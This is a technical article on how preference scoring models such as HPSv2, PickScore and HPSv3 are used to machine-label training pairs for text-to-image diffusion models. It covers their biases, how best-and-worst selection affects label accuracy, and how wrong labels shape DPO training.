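*Guidance* produces a similar effect in ordinary generation. At each step, the generator predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

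$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}}).$$

Very high guidance scales cause oversaturated colours and visible defects. *Guidance Matters* (2026) gives HPSv2's scores for Stable Diffusion XL images of an astronaut riding a horse. The scores rose from 31.45 at a scale of 5.5 to 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20, although the image had begun to deteriorate. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply that 76 percent of people would prefer the last image to the first.

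The same pattern appeared across a set of Pick-a-Pic prompts for HPSv2 and ImageReward, but not for PickScore or the aesthetics predictor. The researchers also designed a guidance method that raised preference scores without improving the images. When they compared eight guidance methods with ordinary guidance of equal strength, the methods' win rates dropped sharply. Much of the apparent improvement had come from stronger guidance, which can raise preference scores.

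The evidence on PickScore's bias is mixed. Shen and colleagues found that it is biased in the opposite direction from HPSv2, towards darker, simpler and less vivid images, which fits the guidance result. But when Ma and colleagues used PickScore to select the best image in repeated rounds of refinement, the final images were oversaturated. Their evidence is a set of example images, and their generators differed from those in the inpainting study. The direction of the bias may depend on the images, so developers should measure it on the generator they are using.

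### Weak reading of prompts

HPSv2 receives much less information than a person does. Wu and colleagues report that it takes images of 224 pixels a side and text of up to 77 tokens (words or parts of words). Shrinking an image from 1,024 pixels a side to 224 leaves about 5 percent of its pixels, so small lettering or a malformed finger can disappear. Any part of the prompt beyond the limit is also lost. PickScore starts from the same network and should have the same limits. HPSv3 takes images of up to 448 pixels a side, which would keep about 19 percent of the same image's pixels.

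Training changed HPSv2's handling of text very little. Its accuracy on HPD v2 was 82.9 percent with the whole text encoder frozen, compared with 83.3 percent for the final model, but only 78.4 percent with the image encoder frozen. The model mainly learned from human choices what attractive images look like, and relied on CLIP's existing ability to process language. Annotators were told to rank attractive, undistorted images first, which probably contributed to this.

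A vision-language base network doesn't remove the problem. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives an example in which the prompt asked for a black-and-white image and HPSv3 scored a colour image higher. That is only one pair, but *HPSv3++* reports a similar weakness on *MJ-Bench*, which tests image quality and the match between image and text separately. HPSv3's accuracy there was 97.6 percent for quality and 69.0 percent for the match.

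The harm from favouring attractive images depends on the prompt. Most recent generators include everything in a request such as "a cat on a rooftop", so the more attractive image is usually the better one. When a long prompt specifies several objects, colours and positions, the more attractive image may leave something out, and a machine label that favours it would then reward the generator for ignoring part of the prompt.

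### Faces, bodies and unsafe images

Some of the scoring models' biases come from people. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) scored edited images of faces with the neutral caption "a photo of a face". Scores from PickScore, MPS, HPSv3 and HPSv2.1 (a later version of HPSv2) rose with the attractiveness of the face, and the effect persisted with other captions. Editing can also change how clean an image looks, so the edited faces alone don't show whether attractiveness caused the higher scores.

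If most people also choose the more attractive face, these labels are correct by the usual measure of accuracy, and a better scoring model would reproduce that preference more closely. A developer might still not want every portrait to look like a fashion model. Accuracy tests can't reveal this problem because the human labels show the same preference.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes more serious cases, found using ReNO, a method that adjusts a generator's starting noise to raise an image's score. Of the scoring models tested, PickScore caused the largest increase in bare skin and in images that a classifier marked as sexual or otherwise unsafe. Raising scores from HPS or ImageReward turned varied groups of people into mostly White ones. These results come from raising scores, so they don't measure how often the models mislabel ordinary pairs.

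Pick-a-Pic may be the source of PickScore's preference for bare skin. If many of the app's users asked for sexual images and picked the most revealing ones, PickScore would have learned to score such images highly. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the user-written prompts for HPD v2 with an automatic classifier and then with DALL·E 2's safety checker. The ReNO experiment doesn't test this explanation. Retraining PickScore without the unsafe pairs and measuring the effect again would test it directly.

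### Results on recent generators

Ma and colleagues report that HPSv2 gives the same average score to three newer generators, Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1-dev, and take this as a sign that its scores don't distinguish between good generators. But the three may be about equally good, since HPSv3 also scores them closely, with averages of 10.27, 10.26 and 10.43 on a scale where Stable Diffusion 2.0 gets −0.24. Equal averages also don't imply that the two images in any one pair get equal scores.

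The spread of scores within a single prompt is more informative. *HPSv3++* reports that HPSv3's scores for different images of the same prompt had a standard deviation of 3.53 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the developers count as familiar, and 2.79 for Qwen-Image, which was new to the model. After the model was trained on human choices between Qwen-Image outputs, the standard deviation doubled to 5.63 for Qwen-Image and hardly changed for Stable Diffusion 1.5. HPSv3 had evidently missed differences between the new images that it could learn to detect, although a wider spread doesn't prove that the ranking is right.

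The same project tested HPSv3 on pairs in which Qwen-Image made both images. HPSv3 chose the image that people found more attractive in 74.5 percent of pairs, and the image that people judged closer to the prompt in 73.3 percent. Both figures are close to its 76.9 percent on HPDv3, but the dataset's automatic filter raised them by discarding only labels that HPSv3 contradicted, each of which would have counted as an error.

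The effect of the filter is easy to estimate. For closeness to the prompt, it reduced 145,000 pairs to 95,000. If HPSv3 is right on 73.3 percent of the pairs that remain and wrong on all the others, its accuracy on the original pairs is

$$\frac{0.733 \times 95{,}000}{145{,}000} \approx 0.48.$$

For attractiveness, where 117,000 of 164,000 pairs remained after filtering, the result is 53 percent. Both figures are close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The calculation assumes that the filter removed the same share of pairs from the test set as from the whole dataset.

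Another possible reason, besides poor judgement by HPSv3, is that images from one strong generator are often about equally good, so many of the original human labels may have been close to random. In that case no model could have matched them well. But the 74.5 and 73.3 percent figures don't show that HPSv3 labels images from new generators almost as reliably as those from familiar ones. A version of HPSv3 with a newer base network scored 77.6 percent on HPDv3, slightly better than the original, but only 67.2 and 67.4 percent on the Qwen-Image pairs. The filter had apparently used the original HPSv3, so it helped this version less.

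*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) tests scoring models without that advantage. More than 90 percent of its human experts agreed on each pair, so disagreement among them explains little of the error. Its images come from generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, GPT-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The benchmark deliberately keeps pairs that are hard for current models, so accuracies are lower than they would be on ordinary pairs.

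Wizwand's page of published results, *Text-to-image preference evaluation on MM-RewardBench T2I 2*, appears to be about this benchmark and listed these figures in May 2026.

| Model | Type | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | General | 70.5 |
| HPSv3 | Scoring model | 60.2 |
| PickScore | Scoring model | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 57.6 |
| ImageReward | Scoring model | 54.0 |

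A second list, Wizwand's *Image Generation Assessment on MMRB2 (test)*, gives HPSv3 58.5 percent, PickScore 57.6 and HPSv2 55. The two lists differ by a point or two for the same models, so small gaps mean little. HPSv3 leads PickScore by less than two points in both lists, compared with 11 on HPDv3. Selecting hard pairs may have narrowed the gap, but we would also expect a smaller gap if much of HPSv3's lead on HPDv3 came from familiarity with that dataset.

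The large commercial models are clearly better on these pairs, while a small general model does no better than PickScore. With an added evaluation method that Wizwand lists as "ARR", Qwen3-VL-8B rises to 62.7 percent and passes HPSv3. *MJ-Bench*, which dates from the time of GPT-4o, found a similar split. Closed commercial models generally did best. Small scoring models beat open vision-language models on image quality and match with the prompt, but did worse on safety and social bias.

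Even the strongest general models have trouble with some prompts that require knowledge of the world. On the WISE prompts in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, which test such knowledge, the models' accuracies ranged from 47 to 66 percent.

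## How are in-domain and in-the-wild training sets labelled?

Developers label in-domain sets by taking pairs that people have already judged and replacing the human choices with a scoring model's. For in-the-wild sets, they generate new images and rank them with one or more scoring models. Label accuracy depends on which images the developers pair. Suppose a model picks the better image in 70 percent of random pairs. If developers pair the highest-scoring of 16 images with the lowest-scoring, about 95 percent of the labels will be correct, but most of the score difference in those pairs will still be error.

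### Relabelling pairs that people have judged

Removing the 12 percent of pairs that users marked as ties leaves 851,293 pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2, covering 58,960 prompts. Relabelled versions, such as *InPO*'s, replace the users' choices with a scoring model's. Pham and colleagues trace relabelling to the original Diffusion-DPO paper, which proposed labels from preference-trained models such as PickScore and from general models such as CLIP.

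PickScore was trained on many of these same pairs, so it may match the users' choices more often here than the 70.5 percent it reached on new pairs. Any extra agreement would come partly from memorizing what one user clicked, including careless clicks, rather than from more accurate scoring. The effect is probably small, because PickScore's training covered slightly less than one pass through its data.

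A developer can also relabel only part of a set. Pham and colleagues started with 5,000 pairs from FiFA, a filtered collection of human-judged pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2 and HPSv2's data. They kept the human labels on 1,250 pairs and used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, to label the other 3,750. On held-out pairs, Qwen's labels matched people's choices just over 80 percent of the time, while CLIP's matched about 50 percent of the time. FiFA's developers selected its pairs for quality, so Qwen might do worse on Pick-a-Pic as a whole.

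### Choosing demonstrations by score

*Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* describes Diffusion-DRO, a method that uses Pick-a-Pic v2's images without its human labels. The researchers ranked the training images by HPSv2 score and kept the top 500, out of about a million images in the dataset, as demonstrations of what the generator should produce.

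The generator itself supplies the losing images. During training, a recent copy of the generator produces noisy images for the prompts, and the method treats the demonstrations as better. Let

$$g(x) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c,t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2$$

be the amount by which the generator in training beats the frozen original at predicting the noise in an image. The loss is

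$$\max\big(m,\; g(x^{\text{own}}) - g(x^{\text{demo}})\big).$$

Minimising the loss trains the generator to denoise the demonstrations better than it denoises its own output. When the difference reaches the limit set by $m$, the loss stops changing and the example has no further effect.

Each demonstration is assumed to be better than the generated image it is paired with, but nobody compares the two. This assumption is reasonable at first because the starting model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, is weak, but it becomes less reliable as the generator improves.

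HPSv2 was not trained on Pick-a-Pic, so the set is only partly in-domain for it. Ranking images across prompts is also a problem, because HPSv2's training compared only images for the same prompt. Adding two points to every score for one prompt would have left the loss unchanged, so nothing in the training makes the score of a dragon image comparable with that of a passenger jet image. The top 500 may therefore include too many images from types of prompts that tend to score highly. Choosing the best image within each prompt would avoid this, and Pick-a-Pic v2 has about 17 images per prompt on average.

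In a user study, people preferred Diffusion-DRO's images to those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 75 percent of comparisons. This suggests that HPSv2 selected high-quality images, although the training method also contributed to the result.

### Ranking new images with several models

Karthik and colleagues built their in-the-wild set, Syn-Pic, from the 58,000 prompts of Pick-a-Pic v2. For each prompt they generated one image with each of four models: Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade. This gave them 232,000 images. Five models then scored every image: PickScore, ImageReward, MPS, HPSv2.1 and VQAScore, which uses a question-answering model to check whether an image shows what the prompt describes.

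Each of the five models compares an image with its three rivals, so every image takes part in 15 comparisons. An image's rank depends on the share it wins:

$$\phi_i = \frac{C_i}{n(k-1)},$$

where $C_i$ is the number of wins, $n$ the number of scoring models and $k$ the number of images. If the four images win 12, 9, 6 and 3 comparisons, their shares are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Counting wins avoids the problem that the models use different scales, but it discards the score margins. It can also rank one image above another that three of the five models scored higher, if the other two models put the second image far down.

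A ranking of four images contains six preference pairs, or 348,000 for the whole set. Their training method, RankDPO, uses all six but gives each pair a weight:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \left|2^{\phi_i} - 2^{\phi_j}\right| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|,$$

where $\tau_i$ is the image's rank, with 1 for the best. With the shares above, the pair of first and last has a weight about 13 times that of the pair of second and third. Errors in the middle of the ranking therefore do little harm, while an error about the best or worst image counts heavily.

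Most of the images differ from those PickScore was trained on, though the prompts match its training data. ImageReward and HPSv2.1 come from projects that used other prompt collections, so the prompts match their training data less closely too. As with HPDv3, a scoring model can get some pairs right just by identifying which image came from the stronger generator. Karthik and colleagues also made a version without this shortcut, in which all images come from Stable Diffusion XL and only the random seed varies.

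Karthik and colleagues estimate that scoring the images with all five models cost less than $20, while generating them cost $185.60. They put the cost of having GPT-4o process the same images at more than $450. For Pick-a-Pic v2, they assumed a price of 5 cents for each of 959,000 human comparisons.

### Taking the best and worst of several candidates

Many developers generate several images per prompt with one generator and keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. An, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *AGFSync*, using newly written prompts as well. They showed GPT-3.5 five examples for each of twelve categories, such as animals, food and transport, and had it write 45,800 prompts. They then used Stable Diffusion XL to make eight images per prompt. To make the images more varied, they added a little random noise to the numerical form of the prompt, which can also make an image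 match the prompt less well.

They ranked the eight images by a weighted score:

$$S = 0.35\,s_{\text{VQA}} + 0.55\,s_{\text{CLIP}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{aesthetic}}.$$

For the first term, Gemini Pro wrote questions about each prompt whose right answer was always "yes", and a question-answering model answered them for each image. All three terms use a scale from 0 to 100. CLIP has the largest weight but may not have the most influence. If a prompt has ten questions, one wrong answer lowers the total by 3.5 points, and an image would need a CLIP score 6.4 points higher to make up for it. Images for the same prompt probably rarely differ that much in CLIP score.

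None of the three components was trained on people's choices between generated images, so these are not machine labels in the strict sense. If a developer replaced the weighted score with PickScore, the prompts and most of the images would be unlike those PickScore was trained on.

Shen and colleagues used the same selection with real scoring models for inpainting. They took prompts and partly masked images from the BrushData dataset, filled each gap 16 times with different random seeds, and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring results. They did this with each of nine scoring models, including PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3, and once more with the average of the models' rankings. Most of these models were not trained on this kind of task. PickScore, for instance, was trained on images made entirely from a prompt, while these candidates differ mainly in the part the generator filled in.

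### Labelling a generator's own output in rounds

Developers can generate and label new pairs after each training round to keep up with changes in the generator. *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this using the generator's own implicit reward to label the pairs, without an outside scoring model.

They first trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2, about 6 percent of the dataset. In the first round, the trained generator made eight images for each of 10,000 new Pick-a-Pic prompts and scored each image by its implicit reward. This reward is roughly $\frac{\beta}{2}\,g(x)$, where $g(x)$ has the same form as in Diffusion-DRO but compares the current generator with a fixed earlier version. They averaged it over ten random choices of timestep and noise, because a single draw is imprecise. The highest- and lowest-scoring images for each prompt became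 a preference pair. They then mixed the new pairs with some of the original human-labelled ones and trained the generator on them with DPO. The second and third rounds repeated this with 20,000 new prompts each.

The prompts resemble those in the human-labelled pairs, but the images come from the current generator and change every round. If the generator learns to overrate a feature in the first round, its implicit reward will also overrate that feature when it labels the second. PickScore, by contrast, would stay the same across rounds, but the images it labelled would gradually become less like those it was trained on.

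PickScore's average rating of the generator's images rose from 20.62 to 20.80 after training on the human-labelled pairs, and to 21.00 after the three rounds. PickScore did not supply the labels, so the rise is not just a result of training on its own preferences. However, every round also included human-labelled pairs, so some of the later gain may have come from training on those again.

### What selection does to label error

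A simple model shows why best-and-worst selection makes labels more accurate. Suppose an image's score is

$$s = q + e,$$

where $q$ is its true quality and $e$ is the scoring model's error. Both follow normal distributions, and the errors are independent of quality and of each other. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between score and quality. For two random images, the chance that the better one has the higher score is

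$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

If this is 70 percent, $\rho = \sin(0.2\pi) \approx 0.59$. Quality then accounts for about 35 percent of the variance in scores ($\rho^2 \approx 0.35$), and error accounts for the other 65 percent.

Now suppose two images differ in score by $R$ standard deviations. On average $\rho^2 R$ of this gap is quality and $(1-\rho^2)R$ is error, and the label is correct with probability

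$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho R}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho^2)}}\right).$$

The score gap between the best and worst of many candidates is large, so the label is usually correct. For each number of candidates, the table averages over the gaps that occur, measured in standard deviations of the score.

| Candidates | Average score gap | Part from quality | Part from error | Correct labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
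| 2 | 1.13 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 70.0 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 0.71 | 1.35 | 83.2 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 0.98 | 1.86 | 91.2 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 1.22 | 2.31 | 95.5 |

With 16 candidates, the share of wrong labels falls from 30 percent to under 5 percent. But quality still makes up only 35 percent of the score gap, the same as in a random pair, because selection makes both the quality difference and the error about three times as large.

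The error matters because a scoring model always gives the same image the same score, so its errors depend on what is in the image. Suppose half of the error variance comes from overrating vivid colours, which people don't care about. The more vivid image would then win in about 69 percent of random pairs, but in about 95 percent of pairs made from the best and worst of 16 images. Nearly all the labels in the second set would be correct, but training on them would still teach the generator to make vivid images.

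These figures hold only if the 70 percent is accuracy against the majority label, measured on pairs like the ones in the training set. Several images from one strong generator may be so similar that the scoring model is right on only 60 percent of random pairs. In that case, selecting the best and worst of 16 images gives about 79 percent correct labels, and quality makes up less than 10 percent of the gap.

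Assuming normal errors may also lead to underestimating the error. If the scoring model occasionally scores an image far too high, a search through many candidates will tend to find such images. The share of error would then grow with the number of candidates instead of staying constant.

### Checking the labels against people

For an in-domain set such as Pick-a-Pic, a developer can compare machine labels with the existing human ones with little extra work. The comparison should use pairs that the scoring model was not trained on, and it measures agreement with one user per pair rather than with a majority of users. For Diffusion-DRO's 500 demonstration images, a developer could do a rougher check by counting how many won their original comparisons.

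An in-the-wild set has no human labels, so the developer has to collect a sample. To estimate an accuracy $p$ to within a margin $d$ with 95 percent confidence, the number of pairs needed is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.03^2} \approx 900$$

for an accuracy of 70 percent and a margin of 3 points. A margin of 1 point would take about 8,100. The developer should draw the pairs at random from the finished training set, with no more than one per prompt, because pairs for the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together.

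Karthik and colleagues assume a price of 5 cents per comparison, so 900 judgements would cost $45, about a quarter of what Syn-Pic's images cost. Having a second person judge every pair would double the cost and show how often people agree, which gives a range for the accuracy ceiling.

An overall figure can hide poor results in parts of a set. Syn-Pic has six pairings of generators, so a sample of 900 would contain about 150 pairs for each, and the margin of error for a single pairing would be about 7 points. Sets labelled in rounds need a new sample every round, because checking the first round's images provides little information about the third's.

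To check whether the scoring model overrates vivid colours, the developer should have people judge random pairs of candidates from the same generator. If it does, people would choose the more vivid image about half the time and the model would choose it about 69 percent of the time, a difference that a few hundred pairs would show clearly. Even a large sample of best-and-worst pairs would not reveal the overrating, because the more vivid image in those pairs is usually also the better one. People would choose it at least 90 percent of the time, much as the model does.

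## How do wrong labels change the model trained on them?

If a scoring model's mistakes are random, the generator learns people's preferences more weakly and needs more training pairs. If the mistakes consistently favour one feature, such as vivid colour, the generator learns to produce more of that feature, and adding pairs doesn't correct the bias.

### From accuracy to flip rate

A developer who wants to estimate the damage needs the flip rate, which has to be worked out from the accuracy. Suppose that in every pair a share $p$ of people prefer the same image, and that the scoring model picks this image with probability $m$. The model matches a randomly chosen person if both pick the majority's image or both pick the other one, so its accuracy is

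$$a = mp + (1-m)(1-p), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad m = \frac{a+p-1}{2p-1}.$$

If 80 percent of people prefer the more popular image ($p$) and the machine's accuracy against individual people's labels is 70 percent, the machine picks the more popular image at a rate $m$ of $0.5/0.6$, or 83 percent. Its labels then have a flip rate of 17 percent. A label from one random person has a flip rate of 20 percent, because a fifth of people prefer the less popular image.

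| Share preferring the majority's image (%) | Flip rate of machine labels at 70% accuracy (%) | Flip rate of single human labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 10 | 25 |
| 80 | 17 | 20 |
| 90 | 25 | 10 |
| 100 | 30 | 0 |

When $m = p$, the two flip rates are equal and the model's accuracy is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is also the rate at which two annotators agree. Under these assumptions, machine labels contradict the majority less often than single human labels do whenever the model's accuracy is higher than that rate.

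The calculation assumes that every pair splits people in the same proportion and that the model's choice on a given pair doesn't depend on who supplied the test label. Real pairs vary, and scoring models usually do better on the clear ones. Suppose half the pairs split people 95–5 and half 65–35, so the average is still 80–20. A model that picks the majority's image in 90 percent of the clear pairs and 63 percent of the close ones still has an accuracy of 70 percent, but its flip rate is 23 percent instead of the calculated 17 percent. Most of its flips are on close pairs, where many people would be happy with either image.

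The formula also requires an accuracy measured against single choices. The HPD v2 test most likely uses averaged rankings, which are already close to majority labels, so converting its figures would correct for disagreement twice. Pick-a-Pic's 70.5 percent includes half points for ties. Accuracy on images similar to the scoring model's training data is also a poor guide to the flip rate in an in-the-wild set.

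### What random flips do to DPO

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, study a simple kind of error in which each label has the same probability $e$ of pointing the wrong way, whatever the pair contains. Take a group of similar pairs in which everybody prefers image $A$ to image $B$. A share $1-e$ of the labels favours $A$, and the rest favour $B$. If $h$ is the difference between the two images' implicit rewards, the average DPO loss is

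$$L(h) = -(1-e)\log\sigma(h) - e\log\sigma(-h).$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(h) - (1-e)$. It reaches zero at

$$h^* = \log\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

Without flips, the slope is always negative, so training keeps widening the gap between the images, though more and more slowly. With flips, training stops widening the gap at $h^*$, where the many small pushes from correct labels balance the fewer, larger pushes from wrong ones.

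Flipped labels also increase the amount of data needed. At the start of training, $h$ is zero, and each correct label pushes it up with a strength of one half, while each wrong label pushes it down equally hard. After $n$ labels, the expected total is $n(1-2e)/2$, with a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{n}/2$. To keep the ratio of the expected total to this bound constant, $n$ must grow in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same factor for a simplified class of models, using a version of DPO corrected for a known flip rate. Their result is an upper bound, so the factors below are rough guides for a real diffusion model.

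| Flip rate (%) | Limit on $h$ | Limit on the predicted preference for $A$ (%) | Data needed compared with clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.20 | 90 | 1.6 times |
| 17 | 1.61 | 83 | 2.25 times |
| 20 | 1.39 | 80 | 2.8 times |
| 30 | 0.85 | 70 | 6.25 times |
| 40 | 0.41 | 60 | 25 times |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | No amount is enough |

In diffusion training, these limits allow only very small changes. With $\beta$ set to 2000, a limit of 1.61 means that the generator's squared error can improve by at most 0.0008 more on the preferred image than on the rejected one. At a flip rate of 30 percent, that maximum falls to 0.0004.

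If 17 percent of the labels on Pick-a-Pic v2's 851,293 pairs were flipped at random, the set would be about as useful as 378,000 correctly labelled pairs. At 30 percent, it would be about as useful as 136,000. Machine labels are cheap enough that a developer can make up for losses of this size by labelling more pairs, as long as the errors are random.

The limit on $h$ applies to groups of similar pairs, because each pair has only one label. A large network that sees the same pairs many times can memorise each label, including the wrong ones, and push $h$ past the limit on those pairs without learning anything useful about new images.

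Most experiments that flip labels at known rates use language models. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained one to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, using a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward. The average reward was 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 with 40 percent of them flipped. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a model won 47.7 percent of comparisons against a reference model before preference training. After training with DPO, it won 83.0 percent with 10 percent of the labels flipped, 81.5 percent with 20 percent flipped and 79.6 percent with 30 percent flipped. Tripling the flip rate reduced the gain from training by about a tenth.

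Wrong labels can do more damage on other tasks. *CompassDPO* (2026) tested flip rates of up to 30 percent on safety training and found plain DPO highly sensitive to them. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swapped 5 to 30 percent of labels. Both studies used language models, so it's uncertain how closely image generators follow the curve between 0 and 50 percent.

As a control in their inpainting study, Shen and colleagues trained two image generators on pairs with randomly chosen winners, which makes half the labels wrong on average. Ratings of the images changed by less than half a point out of 100, as the formula predicts, because $h^*$ is zero at that error rate.

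### Errors that lean one way

Suppose a scoring model gives each image a score $r = q + bv$, where $q$ is the score that would match people's choices, $v$ is how vivid the image is, and $b$ is how much the model overrates vividness. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula for $r$, the DPO loss is lowest at

$$h^* = \big[q(A) - q(B)\big] + b\,\big[v(A) - v(B)\big].$$

Training on more pairs brings the generator closer to this value but does not change $b$. The loss does not distinguish the second bracket from the first, so the generator learns to make vivid images as though people had asked for them.

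Suppose people choose the more vivid of two equally good images half the time, so the correct $h$ is zero. If the scoring model chooses the vivid image 69 percent of the time, training on its labels moves $h$ towards $\log(0.69/0.31)$, or 0.80. Labelling more pairs makes the estimate of this wrong preference more precise. The standard error of the share of vivid winners falls from 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 pairs to 0.15 points with 100,000.

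The limits in the table above don't apply to errors of this kind. If the generator can detect the features that mislead the scoring model, it can fit the wrong labels as well as the right ones. The preferences it learns then approach the scoring model's instead of levelling off at a weaker version of people's.

For this reason, machine labels with a flip rate of 17 percent may be worse training data than human labels with a flip rate of 20 percent. The human flips come from many people with different minority tastes, and those partly cancel out. The machine flips come from one model and may all favour the same feature. (Human labels can share a bias too, such as a preference for attractive faces.)

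A developer can add more labels to get a hint of whether the errors are mostly random or consistent. If they are mostly random, results should improve, or at least not get worse. Pham and colleagues found that plain DPO got slightly worse when they increased the number of machine-labelled pairs from about 8,000 to 98,000. A consistent bias could explain this, but so could the shrinking share of human-labelled pairs in their training data.

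Machine labels can also overstate a preference without getting its direction wrong. If people split 60–40 on a group of similar pairs, training on one human label per pair leads DPO to an $h$ of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, which matches the split. If a scoring model picks the popular image in 90 percent of these pairs, $h$ rises to 2.20. The generator then learns a much stronger preference than people have, even though the flip rate is lower.

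### One label for every denoising step

Diffusion-DPO introduces another error, even when the labels are correct. People judge finished images, but the loss compares noisy versions of those images at randomly chosen timesteps and uses the same label at every timestep.

*Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, by Liang, Yuan and colleagues, compares two images for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". People would prefer the first because both animals are in the right places, although the cat's leg merges into the dog's body. The second has a worse layout but cleaner details. A diffusion model mostly settles the layout in the early steps and the fine detail in the later ones. Labelling the first image as better is therefore right for the early steps, but in the later ones it pushes the model towards the image with the merged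 leg.

In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) divided the denoising process into ten intervals and measured the average size of the implicit reward in each, using 500 Pick-a-Pic v2 pairs. The reward was much smaller in the early steps, so the generator learns preferences less easily there. If people chose an image for its layout, the generator may learn least from their choice in these early steps, which determine layout.

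Liang and colleagues replaced the single label with a new one at each step. Their method, step-by-step preference optimization (SPO), takes a half-finished image and produces four versions of the next step. A scoring model picks the best and the worst of the four, and the generator trains on that pair. The next step starts from one of the four, chosen at random. Because all four come from the same half-finished image, they have nearly the same layout and differ mainly in detail.

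Liang and colleagues built a scoring model that can judge unfinished images. They modified PickScore to take the timestep as an extra input, then trained it on Pick-a-Pic pairs with equal noise added to both images. They used this *step-aware preference model* to train Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Labeller for each step | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 20.53 | 23.79 | −0.16 |
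| Ordinary PickScore | 20.28 | 23.09 | −0.30 |
| Step-aware model without the timestep | 21.19 | 25.84 | 0.14 |
| Step-aware model | 21.43 | 26.45 | 0.17 |

Training with ordinary PickScore as the labeller lowered the generator's PickScore. PickScore had learned only from finished images, and its labels on unfinished ones were evidently poor enough to make the generator worse. Most of the improvement came from training the labeller on noisy images, since the version without the timestep did nearly as well as the full model.

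Labels on very noisy images were harmful even with the step-aware model. Liang and colleagues normally left out the noisiest quarter of the process. When they included it, the final PickScore fell from 21.43 to 19.77, below the original generator's 20.53. Two images that are almost pure noise probably contain too little information for any model to predict which will turn out better.

SPO reduces the mismatch between labels and steps but doesn't remove it. The step-aware model was trained on people's choices between finished images, on the assumption that the better image would still be better after noise was added to both. If people chose an image for its layout despite poor details, the model's training label was still wrong about the details. SPO may work because the candidates at each step have similar layouts, so a preference for good layouts has little effect on which one wins.

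### Nine labellers compared

Shen and colleagues tested how the choice of labeller affects the trained generator. They used two inpainting generators, BrushNet (a diffusion model) and FLUX.1 Fill (a newer transformer trained with flow matching, a related method). Each run trained one generator with DPO for 2,000 steps on pairs made up of the results that one labeller judged best and worst out of 16. For each generator, only the labeller changed between runs.

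The labellers were nine models and an ensemble that averaged their rankings. The models were CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2, HPSv3, the aesthetics predictor, VQAScore, UnifiedReward (a general model for judging images) and Perception Encoder, which relates images to text much as CLIP does.

GPT-4 rated the trained generators' images on two benchmarks, BrushBench and EditBench. It gave each image up to 40 points for appeal, 30 for structure and 30 for matching the prompt. The table shows how each set of labels changed the average rating compared with the untrained generator.

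| Labels from | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| VQAScore | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| CLIP | +0.3 | +0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UnifiedReward | +0.9 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Perception Encoder | +0.9 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +1.0 |
| ImageReward | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| HPSv2 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
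| HPSv3 | +1.2 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| Aesthetics predictor | +2.2 | +1.6 | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| PickScore | +3.3 | +2.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Ensemble | +2.8 | +1.9 | +0.7 | +0.6 |

Training on labels from eight of the nine scoring models raised the average rating in all four columns, and only labels from VQAScore lowered it. Training on random labels changed ratings by up to 0.4 points, so gains no larger than that may be chance. Overall, most of these scoring models still produce useful training labels, although all of them make mistakes.

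The best labeller depended on the generator. PickScore's labels helped BrushNet far more than HPSv2's did, but HPSv2's helped FLUX.1 Fill more. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the scoring models' opposite biases in brightness, colour and detail, which the generators learned from the labels. BrushNet's images were already vivid, so HPSv2's labels made them garish, while PickScore's toned them down. FLUX.1 Fill produces plainer images, which benefited from the colour and detail that HPSv2's labels added.

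If this explanation is right, part of PickScore's success on BrushNet came from a bias that happened to offset a fault in the generator. The same labels could worsen a generator whose output is muted. The explanation rests largely on the researchers' interpretation of example images. Measuring brightness and saturation before and after training would test it.

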